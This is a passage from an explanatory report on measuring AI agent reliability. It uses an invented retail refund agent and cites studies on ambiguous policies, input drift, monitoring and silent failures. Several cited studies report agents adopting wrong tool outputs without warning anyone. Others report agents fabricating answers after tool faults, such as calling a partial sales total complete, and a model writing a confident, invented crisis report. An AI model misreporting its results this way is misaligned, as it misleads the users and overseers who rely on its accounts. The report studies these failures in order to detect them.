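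The retailer should first fix the policy defects that could lead to errors its software wouldn't block. Cao found 15 gaps in the airline policy and two in the retail policy, but only the airline gaps affected any tasks. The retail tools rejected the wrong action however the agent read the text, whereas the airline's tools, according to its policy, didn't check whether a customer qualified for compensation. The comparison covers only two policies, and the airline's was also more complicated. Still, if the retailer's payment tool already blocks a second refund on the same order, an unclear sentence about second refunds can wait.

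### One refund rule, before and after

Suppose the refund procedure contains this subtly ambiguous rule: "Refund items returned within 30 days of purchase." The word "purchase" could mean the day of the order or the day of delivery, and "returned" could mean the day the carrier collected the parcel or the day it reached the warehouse.

A customer orders a coat on 1 May and receives it on 6 May. The carrier collects the return on 30 May, and the warehouse receives it on 3 June. The number of days depends on the reading:

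| | Until the carrier collects it | Until the warehouse receives it |
|---|---|---|
| From the order | 29 | 33 |
| From delivery | 24 | 28 |

The agent should pay under three readings and refuse under the fourth. Reviewers can point out the ambiguity, but the managers have to decide which reading they want. Suppose they choose delivery and collection, and the retailer rewrites the rule:

"Count the days from delivery to the day the carrier collected the return, with the day of delivery as day 0. If the count is 30 or less, go to the next step. If it is 31 or more, refuse. If either date is missing, pass the request to a person."

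The new wording also settles how to handle the borderline day and missing dates. It requires the agent's tools to supply both dates. If the order lookup returns only the order date, the developers have to change the lookup before the new rule takes effect.

### Running the procedure as a test

The retailer can now run the agent on cases with known right answers, including cases on both sides of the limit. The table shows invented results from 20 runs of each case with the old and new wording.

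| Case | Right decision | Correct with old rule | Correct with new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected 10 days after delivery | Pay | 20 | 20 |
| The coat ordered on 1 May | Pay | 13 | 20 |
| Collected 30 days after delivery | Pay | 7 | 20 |
| Collected 31 days after delivery | Refuse | 19 | 20 |
| Collected 60 days after delivery | Refuse | 20 | 20 |
| No delivery date on record | Pass to a person | 2 | 19 |

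A test with only the easy cases, at 10 and 60 days, would have found nothing wrong with the old rule. The test deliberately includes a larger share of borderline cases than the retailer normally gets, so the total score doesn't estimate the error rate for real customers. The retailer has to count how often such cases occur to estimate that rate. If eight of the 500 daily requests resemble the coat and the agent gets 35% of them wrong, the old wording causes about three of the ten daily errors.

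Tests need repetition because an agent may get the right answer by luck when a rule is ambiguous. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row and a 12% chance of passing 20. Even 20 correct runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, so rules that govern large payments need more runs.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) ran each task four times and reported pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 66%.

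Mixed results on one case often indicate ambiguous wording, though an unreliable agent can also cause them. If the agent gives the same wrong answer every time, the answer key may be wrong. One of the airline tasks that Cao examined had no successes in 12 runs by three models. The policy allowed compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. The agents took the change or cancellation to be a condition for compensation, but the person who wrote the answer key did not.

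The next version of that benchmark revised all seven tasks that Cao had identified as affected, but left the policy unchanged. Two tasks that depended on the same unclear clause then had opposite answers. To avoid this, the retailer should correct the rule before writing the expected answers from it.

Some tests use a language model to play the customer, and that model can make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people check conversations from three domains. The simulated customers made errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of those about telephone faults. An error made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telephone ones. Staff should therefore read the failed conversations before they rewrite a procedure.

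After any rewrite, the retailer should rerun the tests for all its rules, since extra detail can distract an agent from other instructions. Barres and colleagues rewrote the telephone policy as detailed step-by-step workflows. The workflows helped the agents slightly in two settings but hurt them in a third, where they already had a list of the correct actions.

### Planting defects to test the reviewers

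A review that finds no defects may mean that the procedure is good or that the reviewers are careless. To find out which, a colleague can plant known defects in a copy of the procedure and count how many the reviewers find. The copy must never reach the live agent.

Suppose the colleague plants 20 defects in the refund procedure, five of each kind:

| Planted defect | Found out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Contradiction with a policy | 5 |
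| Undefined term | 5 |
| Missing exception | 3 |
| Step that the tools can't perform | 1 |

The reviewers found 14 of the 20 planted defects, or 70%. If they also found seven real defects, and found real and planted ones equally often, the procedure had about ten real defects and about three remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted defects, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would leave between one and eight real defects. The reviewers need help from someone who knows the agent's tools.

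Planted defects also tend to be easier to find than real ones, because their author knows what a defect looks like. The retailer can make the test more realistic by putting back old defects that caused wrong refunds, provided the reviewers don't remember them. It should also count how often reviewers report defects that aren't there.

Using two independent reviewers gives a similar estimate without planted defects. If one finds eight defects, the other finds six, and four are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4, or 12. Together they found ten, so about two remain. The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a defect the first one found than one the first missed. But both tend to miss the difficult ones, so the true number is probably higher.

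AI reviewers did poorly in the available test of this work, though companies will be tempted to use them for it. Yang, He and Zhou collected 1,962 concerns that people had raised about changes to instruction files, and had two people verify each one. They then ran the review functions of Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code on the same changes, with access to the whole project. Each tool found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. In the projects' own reviews, 25% of people's concerns were about completeness and factual correctness, compared with 5% of AI reviewers' concerns. The AI reviewers commented far more on structure.

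These figures may understate what a model could do with better instructions. The study used each product's standard review, which covers a whole change and isn't designed for procedures. Another human reviewer might also have missed many of the original reviewers' concerns. Cao used AI tools to suggest ambiguities and had people judge them, which seems a sensible division of work. The retailer can give its own AI reviewer the six questions and the copy with 20 planted defects, and count how many of the defects it finds.

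### Whether better procedures mean fewer failures

No published study appears to link review scores for an agent's procedures to later failures in production. The closest evidence comes from simulated tasks and from coding.

The closest comparison is Cao's, which covers three models on 50 airline tasks, seven of them affected by a gap in the policy. The models succeeded in 37% of runs on those seven tasks and in 51% on the other 43. Results on the affected tasks also varied 1.6 times as much between runs. But a task could count as affected only if at least one run had failed, which lowers that group's average success rate. Most of the difference in success rates also came from GPT-5, which did 32 percentage points worse on the affected tasks, while the other two models did about five points worse.

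Expert ratings predicted success no better in Nandi and colleagues' benchmark, which has 1,811 tasks based on ten invented industrial procedures. Three experts rated each procedure for ambiguity, ease of understanding and the reasoning it required. The researchers then tested two agent designs, both using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. The designs succeeded on 27% and 48% of tasks, and the correlations between success and the experts' ratings were only 0.19 and 0.12. Both designs failed every task for the patient intake procedure, which the experts had rated easiest. With only ten procedures, however, a correlation had to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

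Two studies compared coding agents with and without an instruction file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects with a developer-written file and 300 tasks from projects without one. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Model-generated files lowered it slightly and raised costs by at least 20%. The agents generally followed the instructions, so a failure to follow them doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

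*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested only context files rated "Good" or "Excellent" on a quality rubric. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without the file and 56% with it, while Codex solved 59% without it and 57% with it. The agents failed mostly because of programming mistakes that no file would have prevented. With only 17 tasks, the study had a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect.

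Given these results, a high review score shouldn't be taken as proof that a procedure helps, but the results probably understate how much instructions matter for refunds. A coding agent can learn most of what it needs by reading the code, whereas the refund agent can't work out the retailer's return window from an order record. If the procedure gives the wrong window, the agent will probably use it.

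Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a written specification in a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents. The team built software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. The researchers ran the task about 30 times for each arrangement with each of five Claude models. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with software built by an ordinary team, and how much of that increase came from agents testing the whole system, noticing harm and trying to fix it.

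| Arrangement | Gain in cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Manager writes a safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| One agent is responsible for safety | 26 points | 76% |
| Both | 32 points | 62% |

The specification seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them check more. Its benefits also varied from model to model, and having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. A retailer with a single agent is in a different position, but these results are a reason to make someone responsible for testing each procedure as well as writing it.

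### Checking the link in the retailer's own records

The retailer can investigate the link itself if its traces show which of the 20 refund rules decided each request. It should choose four past weeks when the rules had their current wording and whose errors have had time to surface. Reviewers who haven't seen the error figures then look for defects in the rules. The test uses past errors because repairing a defective rule would prevent the future failures that the defect predicts.

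Suppose the reviewers mark five of the 20 rules as defective. The agent applied those five to 2,800 requests and got 112 wrong, or 4%. It applied the other 15 to 11,200 requests and got 168 wrong, or 1.5%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it rests on 20 rules rather than 14,000 requests. If one of the five rules produced 70 of the 112 errors on 560 requests, the other four had an error rate of 1.9%, barely above the 1.5% for the unmarked rules. The retailer would then have learned about one bad rule, but little about whether its reviews predict errors.

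Complicated situations could also cause both unclear rules and wrong decisions. To measure the effect of the wording alone, the retailer can rerun the 2,800 requests with the old and the corrected wording, as it did to test whether skipped steps caused errors. If the error rate falls from 4% to 2%, the old wording caused about half of the errors.

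## Measuring the quality of what the agent is given

Even with a well-written rule, the invented refund agent decides wrongly if it receives the wrong facts, such as a warehouse record of a return that never happened. Measuring inputs can reveal such problems before they cause errors. The lead time may be weeks if the fault is an outdated document that no request has needed yet, but only seconds if it is an empty field in the request the agent is deciding.

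### Six kinds of input and their defects

An agent's inputs are everything it receives while working on a case, apart from its standing instructions. The last row of the table applies if the retailer has added a second agent to inspect photos of damaged goods.

| Input | Example of a defect | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | No order number | requests without a usable order number ÷ requests |
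| Retrieved documents | The returns page for another country | requests whose retrieved text lacks the relevant rule ÷ requests |
| Database records | No delivery date, or yesterday's warehouse data | records with an empty required field ÷ records; hours since the last update |
| Tool results | A response that breaks off halfway | results that break the expected format ÷ results |
| Memory of earlier contacts | A note that the customer is owed a refund, which the retailer has since paid | notes that contradict current records ÷ notes checked |
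| Messages from other agents | "The item is damaged", with no photo | claims without a supporting record ÷ claims |

Two sources can also conflict, for example when the carrier recorded delivering a return that the warehouse never logged. The conflict rate is the number of cases in which the sources disagree, divided by the number in which both have a record. If the retailer divided by all cases, the rate would fall when a carrier feed stopped working, and the failure would look like an improvement.

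The retailer can measure inputs in three ways. A validity check compares an input with a fixed rule. A sufficiency judgement is about whether the inputs together contain enough information to decide the case. A change test compares recent inputs with those from a reference period.

### Checking inputs against fixed rules

Software can run validity checks on every input as it arrives. For an order record, the rules might be that the price is above zero, the delivery date isn't in the future, and the warehouse data are less than three hours old. The failure rate for each rule is the number of inputs that break it divided by the number it applies to. Small rates add up across rules, so if each of five required fields is empty in 2% of orders, independently of the others, nearly 10% of orders are missing at least one.

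The age of a record should run from the moment the source last confirmed the fact, not from the agent's lookup.

The retailer can also check reference material that many decisions share. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, describes an agent on a healthcare analytics platform. A clinical reviewer asked it for readmission rates since January 2024 among heart failure patients with Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance for older people. The reviewer found that the agent had included patients with Original Medicare, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes that omitted newer codes for heart failure, and started a year too early. The firm's evaluation had missed all three mistakes because the query ran and the output looked reasonable.

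Thoughtworks traced the problem partly to stale clinical definitions and to data labels that didn't separate the two kinds of Medicare. A check could have found both defects before anyone asked a question. The firm now recommends a "truth contract" for each important fact, which sets out the requirement, how to measure it, the tolerance, the owner and the response to a failure. Software would compare the list of diagnosis codes with the approved version, and block the affected data if any code was missing or retired. An input check would probably not have caught the wrong start date, because the reviewer had stated the date correctly. The account comes from the firm, which gives no figures on whether these contracts reduce errors.

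### Valid values that are wrong

A fixed rule can't catch a false value in the right format, and agents often don't catch it either. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools: web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code for arithmetic. They then replaced the relevant part of each tool's result with a plausible error. The adoption rate is the share of these cases in which the error appeared in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate for questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

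| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarising model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

When the search results contained an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the plausible errors in a smaller search test. Errors in two tools at once lowered accuracy more. On 54 tasks that required finding a fact and then calculating with it, the average accuracy of six models fell from over 98% to between 20% and 26% when both results were wrong.

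Because the researchers deliberately corrupted the results, the study shows how much harm a wrong result does but not how often tools return one. The refund agent is probably more vulnerable than the agents in the study, since a model's training data can't show whether a particular coat came back. The retailer needs a second source, such as the carrier's record, to compare with the warehouse's record.

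Agents that adopted an error in search or arithmetic warned the user only 4.2% of the time, although some had noted the conflict in their reasoning. They often made more tool calls after a wrong result, especially with the code tool. The number of tool calls per request may therefore be a useful warning sign, which the retailer could test the same way as its warning about skipped steps.

Instructions helped only a little. Across six models, telling the agent to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced the adoption rate from 40% to 30% for code and from 75% to 70% for search. Labelling the search results as unreliable had about the same effect on search.

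Visible tool failures matter too, though how much depends on the agent and the task. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that randomly rejecting 10% of tool calls noticeably lowered performance, whereas most models that Rabanser and colleagues tested handled tool faults well. The retailer can measure this by feeding known defects to its test copy, such as the malformed responses, reordered fields, renamed parameters and changed date formats that Rabanser and colleagues suggest. Dates are a particular risk for the refund procedure because "03/04" can mean 4 March or 3 April, which are 30 days apart, the length of the return window.

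### Whether the information is enough to decide

An agent may lack information it needs even when every field in a case is valid. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines information as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

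This definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a model judge can apply it to live cases. The best judge in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult examples. For refunds, a checklist can do much of this checking. The rewritten return rule requires a delivery date and a collection date, so a case missing either date is insufficient. A model judge is more useful for free text, such as a complaint that a zip broke after one wash.

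A judge that is right 93% of the time can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 25 of the retailer's 500 daily requests lack necessary information. The judge would flag about 23 of them, along with about 33 of the 475 complete requests, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

Leading models in the study answered 35–62% of questions correctly even with insufficient information, sometimes by guessing between a few options or by using knowledge from their training. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against withholding every answer that rests on insufficient information. When they combined the judge's label with the model's stated confidence, the share of correct answers among those given rose by 2–10%. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may be better at detecting missing information. The retailer has reason to be stricter than the researchers, because an agent that guesses between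 paying and refusing will be right about half the time without any grounds for its decision.

Information can also be sufficient but false. An order record with the wrong delivery date passes this test for sufficiency because the agent can get a definite answer from it.

Giving the agent more text isn't a safe remedy, because it can lower accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in mathematics, general knowledge and coding tasks. With inputs of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24%. Accuracy also fell in most tests when they inserted blank space instead. The effect varied among the older models they studied. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o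 scored 7 percentage points lower in mathematics, while Gemini scored 6 points higher.

Long conversations cause a related problem, because the agent's own earlier mistakes become part of its input. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three small or older models keep track of quantities such as budgets and stock over 100 turns, with a known right answer at each turn. When the input included the whole conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions got no harder. Replacing the conversation with a correct summary of the current state raised accuracy by 52–59 percentage points. A program that knew the right answers wrote those summaries, so ordinary summaries would probably help less.

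The replies stayed fairly coherent and consistent while accuracy collapsed, and Şenol found that no measure of coherence or consistency gave a reliable early warning. The retailer would do better to record the length of each input and the number of turns, and compare the error rates of long and short cases. It can also have the agent look up an order's current state at every decision instead of relying on what it said earlier.

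### Testing whether inputs have changed

A change test needs a reference period in which the agent worked acceptably. One common statistic is the population stability index, which banks use to check whether the mix of loan applicants has changed. The index is the sum over all categories of (c − r) × ln(c ÷ r), where c is the category's current share and r is its share in the reference period. It is zero if no share has changed.

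The table compares one week of 3,500 refund requests with a reference period of 14,000. All the figures are invented.

| Category | Reference share | This week | Contribution to the index | Agent's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 1.5% |
| Electronics | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 2.5% |
| Home goods | 20% | 18% | 0.002 | 2.0% |
| Other | 10% | 12% | 0.004 | 3.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.069 | |

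Analysts usually interpret the index with rules of thumb. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats values below 0.1 as a very slight change and values above 0.2 as a significant one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) puts the upper threshold at 0.25. The retailer's inputs have barely changed by either rule, even though the share of electronics requests has risen by half.

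The same review reports a criticism that these limits ignore the sample size and the number of categories. With the retailer's numbers, the index would exceed 0.003 by chance in only about 5% of weeks, so a value of 0.069 is a real change. With a sample of 50 requests, it would exceed 0.1 by chance about one time in six. The retailer should therefore calculate its own limit for chance variation.

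However, a real change in the mix may hardly matter. If the error rate within each category stays the same, the new mix raises the overall error rate only from 2.0% to 2.1%, or from 70 wrong decisions a week to about 75.

Decisions can also get much worse without any change in the index. Suppose the retailer cuts the return window for electronics from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the procedure. In a week with the reference mix, 700 requests are for electronics. If 8% of them arrive between day 15 and day 30, the agent will wrongly pay about 56 more refunds, and its weekly errors will rise from 70 to about 126. No test of the requests can detect the problem, because the requests look the same. Statisticians call this concept drift, a change in the right answer for the same input, to distinguish it from data drift, a change in the inputs.

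### Studies of changed inputs and errors

Companies often use data drift as a proxy for errors because they can measure it immediately. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that they do so even though drift measures correlate only weakly with actual performance losses. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the notable challenges in monitoring deployed AI. Most of the direct evidence comes from conventional prediction models, which are simpler than agents but face the same problem.

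Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays that an Ontario hospital group took before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their drift test detected the change, with some delay, but the model's average performance across 14 conditions stayed about the same. In further experiments with artificial changes, performance on single conditions changed more than the averages did, which is a reason for the retailer to track errors by category. The test detected a 40% increase in male patients when it had 4,000 images but never when it had 500, and the retailer takes eight days to receive 4,000 requests.

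Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, examined both kinds of drift in 590,540 card transactions. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days of data, then used three kinds of monitor to track its inputs, scores and confidence over five later periods. The tests added noise to some inputs, relabelled some fraudulent transactions as legitimate, or did both. The table shows how often the monitors reacted and the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1.

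| What changed | F1 at day 30 | F1 at day 90 | F1 at day 150 | Periods in which the monitors reacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.142 | |
| Inputs | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and right answers | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
| Right answers only | 0.162 | 0.079 | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

At day 30, the monitors reacted to the noisy inputs, although the noise had done no harm. When only the correct answers changed, the model became almost useless and the monitors detected nothing. The experiment's design guaranteed that the monitors would miss this change, because they received exactly the same data as when nothing had changed. But the retailer would have the same problem if it changed a rule and customers kept sending the same requests. The successful detections are less impressive than they look, because the noise pushed the stability index to at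 least 50 times the usual limit.

Data drift alone can make a model perform worse. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found that the performance of fraud-detection models fell in each successive period, although tests showed no significant change in the relationship between the inputs and fraud.

Only one of these studies, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), used language models. It trained small models on real user prompts and tested them on prompts from later months, other groups of users or other regions. A model judge compared each one's answers with those of a similar model whose training data included prompts from the test setting. The models without such training lost 73% of the comparisons on average. The judge chose only which answer it preferred, so the losing answers weren't necessarily wrong.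 The result may also have little bearing on the refund agent, which relies on a general model and a written procedure rather than on training with past requests. The prompts differed far more between regions than between months, so a retailer should test its agent again before it starts to serve a new country.

Some monitors are designed to ignore harmless drift. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one that generates many slightly different versions of a model's final layer and counts how often each disagrees with the original. It raises an alarm if the highest rate of disagreement is unusual compared with the reference period. On hospital data from 2018 onwards, where the inputs had changed but predictions of death had hardly worsened, this method raised fewer false alarms than the standard tests. In an image test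 where the model had got worse, it detected the decline 74% of the time with only 50 images, while five standard drift tests detected it between 4% and 12% of the time. But on heart-disease data, also with 50 cases, one of those five tests detected the decline 98% of the time and the new method 69%.

The retailer could try a rough version of this by having a second model decide the same requests and tracking how often their decisions differ. The comparison wouldn't detect an outdated return window, because both models would read the same procedure and make the same mistake.

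These results support using a change test to decide what to investigate, as Kore and colleagues recommend. If the share of electronics requests rises by more than chance would explain, the retailer can audit 100 extra electronics decisions. To detect concept drift, the retailer has to rely on its count of rule changes missing from the procedure and on regular audits of real decisions.

### Block, ask, pass on or record

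When a check finds a defect, the software can block the case, ask for the missing information, pass the case to a person, or simply record it. The choice depends on who can supply the correct fact and how often the defect leads to a wrong decision.

| Defect | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No order number | Ask the customer | The customer has it, and the order lookup can confirm it |
| Carrier and warehouse disagree about a return | Pass to a person | Someone can phone the warehouse |
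| Warehouse data more than three hours old | Block, and retry after the next update | A person would see the same old data |
| Retrieved returns policy isn't the approved version | Block every refund that depends on it | The same fault affects them all |
| More electronics requests than usual | Record, and audit a sample | No single request is defective |

Customers shouldn't be the only source for a fact that decides their own claim. The agent can ask the customer which order a request concerns, but it should get the collection date from the carrier.

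As with the warning about skipped steps, a review costs 2.50 dollars and an error costs 80 dollars, so passing a case to a person saves money on average only if the chance of an error is above about 3%. Suppose 60 requests a day give no reason for the return, and the agent gets 2% of them wrong, the same rate as for other requests. Reviewing them all would cost 150 dollars a day and prevent at most 96 dollars of losses, so the retailer should record the defect without sending these requests for review. If the carrier and the warehouse disagree on ten requests a day and the agent gets 20% of those wrong, reviewing them would cost 25 dollars a day and prevent up to 160 dollars of losses.

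The retailer should build these responses into the software around the agent, because agents in the study by Yang and colleagues rarely warned anyone about a doubtful result. The software should also count each defect before it responds. If blocked requests dropped out of the figures, a broken warehouse feed would raise the recorded quality of the inputs.

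## Finding failures that raise no alarm

A broken warehouse feed can make the retailer's inputs look better than they are, and a broken check can do the same for its failure counts. The table uses the invented refund agent as an example to show five ways a failure can occur without raising an alarm.

| Cause of silence | Example | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Success code with no effect | The payment tool answers "OK" but never sends the money | A completed refund |
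| Swallowed error | The warehouse lookup fails, and the software turns the error into an empty list | No item returned |
| Omitted step | The agent tells a customer that a person will review the claim, then never passes it on | A polite, finished conversation |
| Stopped monitor | The nightly comparison of refunds with returned goods hasn't run since Tuesday | No mismatches |
| Plausible report | Half of an order's items load, and the agent calculates the refund from those | A clear explanation of the wrong amount |

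### How a failure stays silent

Software tools answer each request with a status code, and agents tend to trust a code that means success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with slightly wrong queries. Ten ignored a misnamed filter, reported success and counted every record, which made one total 691 times too large. In another test, which could be run on 14 of the databases, six returned fewer records than requested and reported no error.

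Commercial services sold as tools for agents have the same fault. *SilentProbe* (2026) found that one service accepted "full_time" as a job type but answered "internship" with no results and a success code, so an agent could easily tell a student that no internships exist. For another service, 7 of 19 altered queries failed silently where the documentation described the accepted values only in prose, compared with none of 48 where software could check the values.

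Error messages can also lose their meaning before they reach a person. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a daily digest that failed two days in a row because a model provider's free quota had run out. Three layers of software each shortened the error message, and the operator received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".

Omissions are harder to notice because there is no wrong action to find. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,030 runs in which agents wrote or repaired code, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini. In 170 runs the code passed its functional tests but was insecure, and in 48% of those the agent had left out a necessary protection. Some systems included a second agent as a reviewer, but it didn't intercept these failures.

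The last cause in the table is unique to systems that write. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents over 2,100 runs, with a planned tool fault in each run. The agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 17% of the runs, ranging from 5.5% for the best agent to 26% for the worst. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents fabricated an answer in 38% of runs. When the system denied them permission, they fabricated an answer in 15% and reported the failure in 78%. One agent received half the rows of a sales file and reported $32,000 as the total "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750.

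*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a 10–25% rate of invented values or reasons, depending on the prompt, and attributes it almost entirely to whether the tool's response indicates the failure. Adding a single sentence about a named failure state to the prompt cut the rate about tenfold. The retailer's developers should therefore make every tool return an explicit failure message rather than an empty or partial result.

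### When a count of zero means nothing

Because none of these failures changes the lagging indicator, poor leading results alongside good lagging ones may mean that failures have already happened and nobody counted them. Two other explanations are HSE's view that the leading indicator measures the wrong thing and the OECD's suggestion that the failures are still to come.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the same conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge behind the gate had noted suspected bugs in 125. But the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores or notes.

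The retailer can make a zero more informative by reporting how many cases the software checked, as in "0 of 175 large refunds this week". If the checking program stops, the second number falls to zero as well. A long run of zeros can also be suspicious. At the agent's usual rate of one skipped approval every four days, the chance of two weeks without any is about 3%, so the retailer should test the counter before concluding that the agent has improved.

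Managers' confidence is a poor guide to what they are missing. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 85% said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could reliably catch it. The true share is probably lower, because people don't know about the invented answers they missed. In 38% of cases, the organisation hadn't decided which team was responsible for a misbehaving agent.

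### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

The most detailed account of silent failures in real use is Wu's study of a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes, and sends the results to its owner by chat message. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks of its configuration and behaviour.

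Wu investigated 22 incidents from eight weeks in April, May and early June. In each one, the system had been failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures went on for between 13 hours and 60 days without raising an alarm.

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the test computer | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A program that watched for failures crashed and stayed off for 7 days |
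| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without it for 5 days |
| Software hid an error or its cause | 5 | The digest's uninformative "502" message |
| A model or fallback program produced a false report | 4 | An invented industry crisis |
| Someone missed a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

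The invented crisis began when one malformed character made a request fail. A logging mistake then put the error messages into the file that was supposed to give the next model summaries of the owner's notes. Asked to find themes in the file, the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it out as a routine digest. The fix was to redirect the log messages, which meant changing a few characters.

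In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes under a file name that the system reserved for a control file. Because that file was no longer empty, the system switched on a routine that instructed the model to reply with a bare acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Another component deleted the acknowledgement instead of sending it. The user received no replies, although every part worked as designed.

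The backup failure lasted so long because the diagnostic tools failed in the same way as the backups. The operating system had denied them access to the disk, so they returned nothing, and the investigators took this to mean that nothing was wrong. Wu now records a denied check as a separate result. The retailer should do the same, because an auditor who can't open the warehouse records has not confirmed that they are correct.

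People found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow digest or a missing message. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the automatic audit, as it stood before each one, would have prevented none and given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that type of problem. Checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

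Sixty-seven of the checks had never worked. Their instructions were in a field that the checking program didn't read, so for months they ran an empty piece of code and passed. Wu discovered this only after deliberately introducing a violation to test a new check, which passed anyway.

These figures come from one system with one human operator. The operator classified the incidents with Claude, the Anthropic model that helped build the system and draft the paper, without independent coders. The 13 of 15 figure is also their own judgement about future protection. The study left out failures that were still silent when it ended, so the longest silences may be missing.

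The selection of cases matters most for the zero. An incident qualified only if all automatic indicators had looked normal, so the list excludes any problem that the audit caught early. Wu acknowledges this about the software tests, but it applies equally to the audit. The study therefore can't show how many failures audits prevent. Similarly, the 70% found by an unusually attentive owner is a share of only the failures that someone eventually found. But selection can't explain the 67 empty checks or a backup that failed for 60 days while thousands of tests passed.

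### What automatic detectors catch

Researchers have tried to detect failed runs with software instead of relying on people to read the traces closely. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues at IBM, 2025) used 4,275 traces from a stock-market assistant and 894 from a research-writing assistant. The paper's counts of normal and abnormal stock-market traces add up to 4,725, however, which also fits its error rates better. A detector trained on labelled examples correctly classified 98% of new stock-market traces and 95% of new research traces. Another, trained only on normal traces, reached 96% and 90%.

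These results may not apply to omissions. The researchers labelled a trace abnormal if it departed from an expert's expected path, used any agent or tool more than once, or contained a recorded error. They listed missing details in the final answer as a type of silent failure but didn't label traces for it. Repeated calls make a trace longer, and the numbers of steps and tools were among the most useful clues. The failures that both detectors missed included short, normal-looking runs without loops or errors. An agent that forgets to pass a claim to a person would produce a trace like that.

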